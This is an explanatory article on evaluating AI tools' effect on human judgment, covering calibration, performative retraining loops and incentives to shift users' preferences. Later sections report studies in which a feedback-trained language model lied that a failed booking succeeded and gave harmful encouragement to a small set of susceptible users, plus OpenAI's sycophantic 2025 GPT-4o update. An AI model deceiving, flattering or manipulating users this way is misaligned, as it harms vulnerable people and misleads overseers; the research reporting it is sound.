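| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the chosen answer | 0.65 | 0.85 |
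| Share correct | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Overconfidence (the difference) | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | 0.2425 | 0.2675 |

The Brier score is worse in September, even though every other measure a developer would normally report has improved. In March, 60% of answers are right and each scores $0.35^2$, while the 40% that are wrong each score $0.65^2$:

$$0.60\times0.1225+0.40\times0.4225=0.2425$$

The same calculation for September gives $0.65\times0.0225+0.35\times0.7225=0.2675$. Users would have scored better by answering 50% to everything.

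Rearranging the calculation separates accuracy from overconfidence. If everyone states confidence $c$ and a share $a$ of answers is correct, then

$$a(1-c)^2+(1-a)c^2=a(1-a)+(c-a)^2$$

Between March and September, the accuracy term falls from 0.2400 to 0.2275, an improvement of 0.0125. The overconfidence term rises from 0.0025 to 0.0400, a loss of 0.0375, which is three times as large. The score would have improved if confidence had risen to less than about 0.77. The formula also shows why the Brier score rewards honesty. Someone who believes an answer has probability $a$ of being right gets the lowest expected score by stating exactly $a$.

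These figures assume that everyone states the same confidence, and the developer can't calculate a real Brier score from averages. Suppose September's users averaged 0.85 because those who were right said 0.95 and those who were wrong said about 0.66. The score would be 0.156, much better than March's. Users who know which of their answers are shaky have useful knowledge that the averages hide. In 1973, Murphy divided the score into parts that allow for this:

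$$\text{Brier score}=\text{uncertainty}-\text{resolution}+\text{reliability}$$

*Uncertainty* depends only on how often the event happens. *Resolution* measures how well people's probabilities separate the cases where it happens from those where it doesn't. *Reliability* measures the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, so despite its name, a reliability of zero is perfect.

Users can be better off even when their Brier score is worse. If they only need to pick the more likely answer, September's users do better because they are right more often. Their overconfidence matters when they have to decide whether to check another source, warn a friend or risk money. The developer should report accuracy and overconfidence as well as the Brier score.

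The two measures also need different sample sizes. With one judgment per person, a study would need nearly 1,700 people each month to have an 80% chance of detecting the change in the example's Brier score at the usual 5% significance level. It would need only about 165 to detect the rise in overconfidence, because that rise is so large.

### When feeling informed and being informed agree

Confidence and accuracy rose and fell together in the fact-checking trial by Churina and colleagues, which had 961 participants. Right after using the system, people's confidence averaged about 4.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.8 among people who had read unrelated news. Ten days later, when they judged the same claims again without the system, their confidence had dropped to about 3.75 and their accuracy had dropped from about 85% to 58%. The news readers' confidence had hardly changed. Because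 a five-point scale doesn't give probabilities, we can't tell from these ratings whether people's confidence matched their accuracy at either time.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for or against it. In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked with a version of GPT-4o with nearly all safeguards removed. Average belief, initially about 55 out of 100, rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. Since 91% of the theories were false, arguing for them mostly made people's beliefs less accurate. For a false theory, moving from 55 to 68.6 raises the squared error from 0.30 to about 0.47.

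People nevertheless rated the chatbot that promoted the theories more highly. They gave it 6.15 out of 10 for providing new information, compared with 5.14 for the debunking chatbot, and 4.11 out of 5 for the quality of its arguments, compared with 3.84. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more with the promoting chatbot, and they saw it as less adversarial. Costello and colleagues suggest this may be because people had picked theories they found partly credible, so only the debunking chatbot had to challenge their views. A second experiment, with the standard version of GPT-4o, gave similar results, although the difference in trust was no longer statistically significant.

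An AI model with web access judged whether the theories were false, so the answer key in this study was not independent of AI. That model and the one people talked with came from different companies, which makes shared mistakes less likely. The judging model would have to be wrong about a large share of the theories to reverse the result.

Forecasting trials have found large average benefits. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions. Those who used either of two advanced assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than those who used a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. The researchers designed one of the advanced assistants to be overconfident and neglect base rates, so even a flawed assistant can make people's forecasts more accurate.

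In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) found that an average can hide very different effects on individuals. In this pilot study, people worked in teams of three but each entered their own forecasts on live questions from Polymarket, a betting market. Ming multiplied Brier scores by 100, so always answering 50% scores 25.

| Forecasters | People | Average score (lower is better) |
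|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| With AI, mostly adopting its answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| With AI, using it to check an earlier guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| With AI, reasoning back and forth with it | 9 | 3.8 |

People with AI averaged about 13.6 overall, only slightly better than people without it, and the models alone averaged 5.5. Another 30 people used a model that withheld answers and prompted them to reason instead. Those who reasoned back and forth with it scored 4.2, far better than people without AI, while those who would otherwise have copied its answers did no better than people without AI. The 30 rated their satisfaction at only 1 to 2 out of 10, so their ratings didn't show who had benefited.

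Ming's results need to be replicated, and a replication is in preparation. Ming sorted people into styles after watching how they worked, so the styles may not have caused the differences. Two of the groups also have only nine members. One participant's score was negative, which is impossible for an average of squares. Ming excluded that person, but the error is a reason to check the other scores.

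### Accuracy, calibration and lasting change

People can become more accurate without learning how confident to be. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely white blood cells in images were to be cancerous. They first practised with correct answers, then with an AI that was right 94% of the time, and finally judged 120 new images alone. The AI's probabilities expressed less confidence than its accuracy justified. One group saw these probabilities unchanged, another saw them adjusted to match the AI's accuracy, and a third saw only its classifications.

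In the final test, all three groups classified 3 to 4 percentage points more images correctly than at the start, with no detectable difference between them. Every group had seen an AI, so practice alone may explain this gain. A developer who counted only correct answers would have rated the three displays equally good, but only people who had seen the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, with their reliability error falling from 0.063 to about 0.04. This group's reliability and resolution at the start imply a Brier score of about 0.255, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, even though they classified 70% of images correctly.

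It is unclear how often AI makes people overconfident. Koch (2026) reviews the research in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* and concludes that language models can improve people's work while making them worse at judging it. But in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-item final test, and every group did better on average than it had predicted. People without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 items and people with ordinary AI help by 0.53, but the differences between groups could easily be due to chance. The developer should therefore test for the September overconfidence in the example rather than assume it.

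Following people for longer can also change the apparent benefit. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared an AI conversation aimed at people's misconceptions with a neutral AI conversation and a textbook reading. The researchers measured belief in the misconceptions from 0 to 100 before and after the session, and again ten days and two months later. Immediately afterwards, the targeted conversation had a 9.8-point advantage over the textbook. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), a reanalysis of data from 375 participants, found no detectable change in this advantage after two months, but found that the advantage over the neutral conversation had shrunk.

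These results suggest that both corrections faded at about the same rate, so a developer who compared the AI only with a textbook might think its effect was permanent. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out some change in the AI's advantage over the textbook. By two months, 20% of the neutral group had dropped out, compared with 11% of the targeted group, but the main results held in the reanalysis even if the missing people's beliefs were up to 30 points higher or lower than estimated.

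### Questions without settled answers

The main objection to outcome anchors is that they exist only for questions with settled answers, and much of what people reason about together has no settled answer. Suppose residents use the assistant while debating whether to close a street to cars. It may take years to learn whether accidents fall, and no result will ever show whether a quieter street is worth a longer drive. A developer who scores only what can be checked may measure the least important part of the debate.

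One reply is to measure how people reason. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants in an AI-supported fact-checking task chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. They also reported whether they had relied on the AI's verdict, its explanation, the evidence or their own knowledge. The assistant's developer could record how often users open a source that contradicts their view. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) suggests two measures for cases without a known answer: *consistency*, which means judging similar cases similarly, and *discrimination*, which means judging dissimilar cases differently.

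Good process doesn't guarantee good conclusions. Someone who adopts all of the assistant's opinions may be perfectly consistent and often wrong. Churina and colleagues cite research in which asking people to search online for evidence about a false claim could increase their belief in it. In their own trial, one version of the system guided people through the evidence without giving a verdict. These people used an average of 4.0 out of five checking strategies, compared with 3.1 for those who only received a verdict, but were no more accurate, either immediately or on new claims ten days later.

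The developer can check a process measure on questions that have answers. If users who open contrary sources are also right more often about settled claims, the developer has some reason to trust the measure on other questions. But the relationship may depend on the conditions. In an exploratory analysis by Rani and colleagues, people whose chatbot asked more guiding questions were better at spotting fake news before each session (a correlation of 0.46) but slightly worse while using the chatbot (−0.18). The researchers examined 21 conversational strategies, so some of these correlations may be due to chance.

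Another reply is to use settled claims to estimate the bias in users' judgments of unsettled ones. Suppose users are 85% confident about settled claims and right about 65% of them, so they are overconfident by 20 points. If they are 80% confident about claims nobody can yet settle, the developer subtracts 20 points and estimates that they will be right about 60% of them. This assumes that users are equally overconfident about both kinds of claim.

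There are good reasons to doubt this assumption. Claims with a known answer are often easier for an AI, which can look the answer up. On a benchmark of real claims, the system tested by Churina and colleagues scored 0.80 out of 1 at identifying refuted claims and 0.68 at identifying supported ones, but only 0.23 when evidence was missing or conflicting. The three systems they compared it with scored even lower on that last group. If an assistant still gives confident verdicts on such claims, its users will be most overconfident where the developer can't measure it. Naveed and Fain's four personas did about equally well on plain factual questions but very differently under pressure from a user, so a test of easy facts would have missed the difference.

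Resolved forecasts can also be unrepresentative. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that only a fraction of the questions on ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting, have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. A bias estimated from forecasts of next week's prices may not apply to forecasts of a policy's effects in ten years.

The developer can test the assumption with claims that settle late. In March, it records users' confidence about several hundred open claims, and in September it checks the ones that have settled. Suppose users were 80% confident about those claims but right about only 50%. They were overconfident by 30 points, so subtracting 20 would have removed only two-thirds of the bias. The developer needs about 200 settled claims to have an 80% chance of detecting this ten-point difference, even if thousands of people judge each claim.

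Claims that settle within six months may still differ from those that take ten years. If overconfidence is 20 points for claims that were already settled, 25 for those that settle within a month and 30 for those that take six months, the developer has reason to expect more than 30 for slower claims, but can't say how much more. For policies whose results take years, the developer can shorten the wait by asking about early effects, such as traffic on neighbouring streets after three months, although these may not last.

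None of this helps with the part of the debate about values. The developer can check residents' forecasts about accidents and traffic, and correct them for overconfidence if the test supports it. But subtracting 20 points from a resident's support for closing the street would make no sense, because no outcome could show that they value quiet too much.

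## What repeated retraining on user scores converges to

Developers also use scores to build the next version of a tool. Suppose the developer of the claim-checking assistant trains a model to predict the rating each kind of answer will get, and each new version gives more prominence to the kinds with the highest predicted ratings. Users get used to that version, their ratings change, and the developer trains again on the new ratings. After some rounds the tool may stop changing, but the version it ends up with can be a bad one.

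### Stable versions and optimal versions

Perdomo and colleagues describe such loops with a *distribution map*. Write $\theta$ for a model's settings and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that people produce once the developer deploys it. The map assigns each $\theta$ its own data. If the loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on a data point $z$, its *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it brings about:

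$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data it produces:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is stable if it scores best on the data collected after its own release, so retraining on that data returns the same model. All models are compared on that one dataset, as if people would behave the same way whichever model the developer released. An optimal model is the one that scores best when each model is evaluated on the data its own release would produce.

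Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. In a simplified version, the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the published forecast is 50%, and each further percentage point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the chance of heads. The stable forecast is 75%, because the coin then lands heads exactly 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is about 83%, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. Its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable forecast, because the exaggeration makes the coin more predictable. Performative optimality therefore rewards steering outcomes as well as learning to predict them, and a system that plans over many steps can steer its users much further.

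### How retraining can reach the worst version

In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove that a stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model. Their formula can describe the level of detail $\theta$ in an assistant's verdicts, from 0 to 1, if users learn to value detail by getting it. Suppose users who are used to level $\theta$ value each unit of detail at $0.75\theta$, and the effort of providing that detail subtracts $\theta^2/2$ from the total value. A fully detailed assistant then has a net value of $0.75 - 0.5 = 0.25$.

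The developer now retrains, treating users' current value of 0.75 per unit as fixed. Cutting detail to 0.75 therefore appears to raise the net gain to 0.28. But users who get less detail come to value it less, at about 0.56 per unit, so the actual gain is 0.14. The developer cuts detail to 0.56 in the next round and continues towards zero in later rounds, where the gain is also zero. Each cut is the best response to the data the developer has at the time. The final version is stable because users who never see detail place no value on it, so their ratings give the developer no reason to restore it.

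Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber. A developer can check stability by collecting current data, retraining and seeing whether anything improves. Checking optimality is harder, because current data generally can't show how people would respond to a version they haven't used.

### The classical condition for convergence

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if the model influences the data weakly enough. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most that the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit. They measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, which counts how much probability has to move and how far. Let $L$ be the most that the slope of the loss can change per unit change in the data, and let $\gamma$ be the minimum curvature of the loss. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable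 point by at most

$$\rho=\frac{\varepsilon L}{\gamma}$$

so retraining converges whenever $\rho<1$. If $\rho$ is 0.5, three rounds remove at least 87.5% of the distance. The condition guarantees convergence but not a good result. In the example about detail, $\rho$ is 0.75, and retraining converged on the worst version available. Miller and colleagues' formula gives that result whenever $\rho$ is between 0.5 and 1.

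Retraining may never settle if a small change in the forecast can abruptly change people's behaviour. Suppose drivers avoid a road when an app puts the chance of a jam at 50% or more, and crowd onto it otherwise. After a forecast of 100% the road is clear, so the retrained app forecasts 0%, and the road jams. The forecasts alternate forever, and there is no forecast that retraining would leave unchanged.

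Jumps are common because people often act on cut-offs, as when doctors treat every patient above a certain risk. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the assumption of weak, smooth influence "patently false in practice". They show that a random mixture of models can be stable even when no single model is. For example, the app could randomly forecast either 50% or 49% each day. The road would then jam on about half the days, and no single forecast would have done noticeably better on the resulting data.

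Their method finds a stable mixture for any distribution map, provided the loss is convex, meaning it has no separate dips where a search could get stuck. The number of versions it has to deploy grows roughly in proportion to the number of adjustable settings. That may be practical for a developer tuning ten settings, but not for one retraining a language model with billions of them. A stable mixture can also be bad, since it too only has to be best for the data it produces.

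### The stable signal

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what happens when a model's influence is strong. Hardt assumes that part of every score doesn't depend on which system the developer deployed. This part is the *stable signal*. For an item $x$, the expected score $Y$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x]=s(x)+\beta\,h(x)$$

where $s(x)$ is the stable signal, $h(x)$ is the deployed model's prediction and $\beta$ is the strength of the feedback. In Hardt's main example, a platform predicts how long visitors will watch a video. The signal might be the video's quality, and the feedback arises because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently.

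To retrain, the developer chooses for each item the prediction $a$ that minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large predictions, $\mathbb{E}[(a-Y)^2]+\delta a^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$2(a-\mathbb{E}[Y])+2\delta a=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a=\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y]}{1+\delta}$$

If $f_t$ is the prediction deployed in round $t$, the next one is

$$f_{t+1}=\frac{s+\beta f_t}{1+\delta}$$

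At the limit, the old and new predictions are equal. Solving for that value gives

$$f_\infty=\frac{s}{1+\delta-\beta}$$

Each round multiplies the distance to the limit by $\beta/(1+\delta)$, so retraining converges from any starting point when $|\beta|<1+\delta$. A large enough penalty $\delta$ therefore makes retraining converge however strong the feedback $\beta$ is. With $\beta=1.2$, predictions grow without bound if there is no penalty, but converge for any $\delta$ above 0.2. Developers normally use such a penalty to keep a model from fitting noise.

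If $\beta$ is the same for every item, retraining divides every signal by the same number. With no penalty and $\beta=0.3$, signals of 0.6 and 0.5 lead to scores of 0.857 and 0.714. Both scores are too high, but their order and ratio are correct. Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking but not the absolute numbers. Even if display accounts for 90% of a click and quality for only 10%, retraining eventually ranks items by quality.

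Reaching that point may take a long time. With $\beta=0.9$ and no penalty, removing 90% of the initial error takes 22 rounds, or more than five years of quarterly releases. Keeping all the old ratings in the training data makes progress far slower. Hardt analyses language models trained on a growing pool of text, where each round adds some real text and some text from the current model. If real text makes up 10% of each addition, halving the remaining error eventually requires increasing the total number of rounds about a thousandfold.

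Feedback can also be negative, for instance if a high predicted rating leads the assistant to overpromise. With a signal of 0.6 and $\beta=-0.5$, successive predictions are 0.6, 0.3, 0.45 and 0.375, converging to 0.4.

### How flattering answers can overtake accurate ones

Hardt's examples involve videos and clicks, so applying the rule to users' ratings of an assistant goes beyond them, and the numbers here are hypothetical. Suppose the claim-checking assistant can give plain accurate answers or flattering ones, and users rate them on a scale from 0 to 1. Plain answers have a signal of 0.6 and weak feedback, $\beta=0.1$. Flattering answers have a signal of 0.5 and strong feedback, $\beta=0.5$, because users who hear more flattery come to expect it and rate it higher. Predictions start at zero and there is no penalty.

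| Round | Plain accurate answers | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.660 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.666 | 0.875 |
| Limit | 0.667 | 1.000 |

The order flips in the second round and stays reversed. By round ten, the predicted score for flattering answers is within 0.001 of its limit. The developer will see that predictions match the ratings, retraining changes nothing and the score is nearly perfect, but half of that score comes from the feedback loop. The score stops moving once the loop has settled, which can happen whether or not the answers are good.

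The calculation also assumes that users keep rating both kinds of answer. A developer who dropped plain answers after round two would have no new ratings that could bring them back.

Whether flattery has a larger $\beta$ is an open question. Cheng and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot raised people's trust and their intention to return, which makes a larger $\beta$ plausible, but they didn't follow ratings through successive rounds of retraining. The stable signal is the part of a score that the deployed system doesn't influence, so it tracks quality only as well as people's uninfluenced ratings do. Cheng's participants rated sycophantic replies more highly from the start, so the signal itself favours flattery, and a method that recovered it perfectly would still rank flattering answers first.

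### Recovering the signal from three versions

The developer can estimate $\beta$ without waiting for the loop to settle. Each change in the prediction is $\beta/(1+\delta)$ times the change before it, so with no penalty the ratio of two successive changes equals $\beta$. For flattering answers,

$$\beta=\frac{0.875-0.75}{0.75-0.5}=0.5,\qquad s=0.75-0.5\times0.5=0.5$$

The same calculation for plain answers gives $\beta=0.1$ and $s=0.6$. Ranking by $s$ instead of the latest score puts plain answers first again.

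Sampling error can make this estimate very inaccurate. Suppose ratings of flattering answers are 0.02 too high in the first round, 0.02 too low in the second and 0.02 too high in the third. The predictions are then 0.52, 0.74 and 0.89, and the estimates are $\beta=0.68$ and $s=0.39$. For plain answers, whose true changes are much smaller, the same errors would give an estimate of $\beta=1.9$.

The errors also compound, because the developer deploys the first mistaken prediction and it affects the next round's ratings. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, show how to include this inherited error in the margin of uncertainty. In their experiments, intervals from methods that ignored it missed the true value much more often than they should, even after repeated retraining.

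### When a penalty restores the order

A penalty can also restore the order, but in this example it has to be large. With penalty $\delta$, plain answers end up ahead when

$$\frac{0.6}{0.9+\delta}>\frac{0.5}{0.5+\delta}$$

which requires $\delta>1.5$. At $\delta=2$, the limits are 0.207 and 0.200. The order is right, but the scores are well below the signals and so close together that modest sampling error could reverse them. If the flattering answers' signal were 0.59 instead of 0.5, the penalty would have to exceed 23.

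Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli (2025), in *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning*, ask which regularization penalty brings predictions closest to the true signal when feedback strength differs between features. They test the trained model on data that no model has influenced, much as a developer might compare predictions with ratings from people who have never used the assistant. In their simplest model, where features are uncorrelated and equally variable, the best penalty for moderate feedback is roughly the average feedback strength. The penalty can remove the error completely only if feedback is equally strong for every feature. Otherwise, the remaining error grows as the strengths become more unequal.

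Setting the penalty to 0.3, the average strength in the assistant's case, gives limits of 0.5 for plain answers and 0.625 for flattering ones. These are much closer to the signals than the limits without a penalty, 0.667 and 1.0, but the flattering answers still wrongly score higher. A developer who chooses the penalty to bring the limits close to the signals could therefore keep promoting the worse answers.

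When only the ranking matters, Hardt suggests rescaling all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. This recovers the right proportions under positive feedback of any strength, provided the feedback is equally strong for every item. For the assistant, feedback strength differs between plain and flattering answers. With rescaling, the predictions settle at about 0.59 for plain answers and 0.81 for flattering ones, so flattering answers still rank higher.

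Adding ratings from fresh raters reduces the feedback itself. If a share $w$ of the ratings comes from people whom the deployed version hasn't influenced but who otherwise share the users' standards, each $\beta$ shrinks to $(1-w)\beta$. Plain answers lead again once $w$ exceeds 60%, and their scores don't shrink as they do under a large penalty. However, collecting most ratings from people who have never used the product may be expensive.

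### When the signal or the feedback changes

The developer can work out $\beta$ from three versions only if the signal and the feedback stay constant. Suppose flattering answers have no feedback, but their signal rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and then 0.875 because rival products make flattery fashionable. The predictions will be exactly those in the table, and the developer will wrongly conclude that $\beta$ is 0.5. Such outside changes do happen, as when voters on Chatbot Arena grew harsher towards pairs of models that had stayed the same.

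*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) studies data that change partly because of the deployed model and partly for outside reasons. The stable and optimal models may then change over time, so the study judges each version a developer deploys against a changing target. Hardt shows that the effect of the starting model can still fade with retraining, as long as the feedback always stays below a fixed limit that depends on the penalty. The predictions settle down if the signal and feedback do, and they end up in a repeating cycle if both follow a seasonal pattern.

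A randomised comparison would separate feedback from outside change. The developer could randomly split users into two groups and, on the same date, give one a version that uses a prediction of 0.5 for flattering answers and the other a version that uses 0.75. If the groups' ratings average 0.75 and 0.875, dividing the 0.125 difference in ratings by the 0.25 difference in predictions gives $\beta=0.5$. A change in fashion can't explain the difference in ratings because it would affect both groups.

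### When wrong predictions cost trust

People's trust in a system can also change the feedback. Someone who has caught the assistant in several mistakes may stop adopting its views, which would lower $\beta$. The basic distribution map leaves this out because it assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever happened before.

*Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2024) models trust with a game. Each member of a group decides whether to pay to cooperate. If enough cooperate, everyone's money is safe, and otherwise everyone may lose it. A central system publishes a prediction of what each person will do, and people weigh the predictions against their own expectations according to how much they trust the system.

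After each round, people update their trust by Bayes' rule. If $\tau$ is someone's trust, $p$ the probability that the system gave to what happened, and $q$ the probability that the person would have given it, the new trust is

$$\tau'=\frac{\tau p}{\tau p+(1-\tau)q}$$

Suppose someone whose trust in the system is 50% expects a neighbour to cooperate with probability 80%, and the system predicts 90%. If the neighbour cooperates, trust rises to 53%. If not, it drops to 33%, and the next prediction will influence this person's actions less.

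Predictions can still be accurate while outcomes are bad. Góis and colleagues prove this for a single group whose members trust the predictions completely. Suppose 50 of 100 people must cooperate, and the system predicts that 70 will. Everyone concludes that their own contribution isn't needed, so nobody cooperates. The retrained system then predicts that nobody will cooperate, so each person thinks cooperating alone would be pointless. From then on, the predictions are perfectly accurate and the group does as badly as possible. In this example, only a first prediction of exactly 50 cooperators avoids the collapse. If the first prediction is random, it is less likely to hit the right number in larger groups, so the probability of ending up with no cooperation approaches 100% as groups grow.

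The researchers find that when trust can change, a system designed to increase cooperation may have to make some inaccurate predictions and then regain the trust it loses as a result. In a group of three, trust therefore rises and falls repeatedly. These results come from mathematics and simulations, not from experiments with people.

Lost trust could help the developer of the claim-checking assistant. If mistakes in flattering answers made users trust them so much less that their $\beta$ fell from 0.5 to below 0.25, plain answers would regain the lead without any penalty. But a mistake can reduce users' trust only if they discover it. After every round, the players in the game see what their neighbours did, whereas someone who accepts a flattering verdict on a rumour may never learn that it was wrong. Users can also come to trust a system more when it correctly predicts a bad outcome that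 it helps to cause. In the group of three, a system that always predicts that nobody will cooperate is always right, and trust in it approaches 100%.

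## When a system gains by changing its raters

A developer who retrains a tool on current ratings treats users' standards as fixed, so any change in those standards is a side effect. But a developer can also train or choose versions using ratings that people give after a version has had time to change their standards, and a version can then win because it changed them.

Suppose an update shortens the claim-checking assistant's verdicts. Ratings drop by 4 points at once because users miss the detail. As users come to expect less, ratings climb towards a level 10 points above that low, covering half the remaining distance every four weeks. The update is 1.1 points behind the old version after two weeks but 4.8 points ahead after twelve. Any comparison made after about three weeks favours the worse verdicts.

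A system can gain by changing its raters even if nobody intends it to. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward during training. They reserve *intent* for systems that we can understand as planning how their behaviour will serve an objective. A system may never act on an incentive, for example because it has too little training data. If its outputs barely affect people, it has little incentive to change them.

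### Three ways to end up with easier users

In an A/B test, the developer selects the version to keep, and the system needs no model of its users. Each test produces only one choice between versions, so the selection pressure is weak. It accumulates if the developer runs dozens of tests a year and the winning versions tend to be those that make users less demanding.

In reinforcement learning within a conversation, the developer rewards answers that lead to a good rating, and training makes similar answers more likely. Over thousands of conversations, a model can learn what pleases a particular kind of user, or how to improve someone's mood before they give a rating. The training doesn't account for effects that appear months later.

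If the developer instead trains a system to maximise the total of a user's ratings over several months, a disappointing answer today can raise that total by making the user easier to please later. In the example, shorter verdicts lower ratings at first, but later gains make up for the losses after about six and a half weeks, so the total is higher over any longer period.

### Recommenders that shift preferences

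In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated planning of this kind. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle, and users mostly chose items close to their taste. Over time, users' tastes moved towards whatever they expected the recommender to show them. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

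The researchers compared a myopic recommender, which maximised engagement at the next step, with a long-horizon one, which maximised engagement over the whole interaction. The long-horizon recommender drove nearly everyone's taste to one region of the circle. The myopic one pushed tastes in the same direction, but less strongly.

To measure the shift, Carroll and colleagues scored the items users chose by three sets of preferences: those users held at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed with a recommender that showed random items. They called changes under the random recommender *natural preference shifts* and treated them as a "safe" reference. They also trained versions of both recommenders to maximise the sum of all three scores, which penalised the recommenders for moving users away from the second and third sets of preferences.

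| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender has the best score in the first column, the only one a developer would normally see. But its users chose items that they would, on balance, have disliked if their tastes had developed naturally. The gap between the first and last columns, which measures the induced shift, is 8.58 for the long-horizon recommender, 3.70 for the myopic one and 0.71 for the long-horizon one with the penalty.

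A real developer can't observe preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from simulated users' past choices. When they used it to evaluate the recommenders, it correctly ranked the unpenalised long-horizon one below the penalised one. But it estimated the unpenalised recommender's induced shift at 3.53, well under half the true figure.

These results show that the incentive can lead a system to shift users' preferences, but they don't show that this happens in commercial recommenders. The researchers built their environment to reward such shifts, and they acknowledge that real people's preferences change in more complicated ways.

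### Language models trained on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the second route, reinforcement learning within a conversation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to avoid harmful answers. In each round, Llama talked with users simulated by another language model, and the researchers trained Llama on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

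In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, it learned to encourage people who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because the simulated users rewarded support.

The researchers then made only 2% of users in the therapy setting responsive to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when they weren't described as gullible.

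An average score can easily hide the targeting of a few susceptible users. If 2% of users raise their ratings by 40 points and nobody else changes, the average rises by only 0.8 points. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also failed to distinguish the original model from the one trained with a user group in which 2% were susceptible.

This experiment mostly concerns finding people who already rate bad answers highly. It comes closest to changing raters in a setting where users ask whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks, more users went ahead, and their good experience raised their later ratings. The researchers had built that good experience into the set-up, which they call unrealistic.

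The conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges, so users' standards had no time to change. In exploratory runs with up to ten exchanges, training was unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour, but no real users took part. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which real people rated answers, and training on human feedback led models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions.

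A later paper, *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), examines whether users need to have such weaknesses. It includes an experiment that continuously updates a model on feedback from simulated users with harmless preferences, some of whom give only praise and accept refusals without objection. The simulated users run on a frozen model, so this experiment also can't show how a person's standards change.

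### OpenAI's April 2025 rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in training and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

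Before the release, a small number of users tried the update in an A/B test. OpenAI usually looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in such tests, and the results suggested that people liked the update. Automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this decision was wrong.

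On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about a day. It then promised to include sycophancy tests in its release process, to let volunteers try some models before launch, and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) also report, in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that the update had beaten several other candidates in the test. Four employees told them that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day. The rollback didn't end the problem. OpenAI went back to its late-March version, one of the recent updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic.

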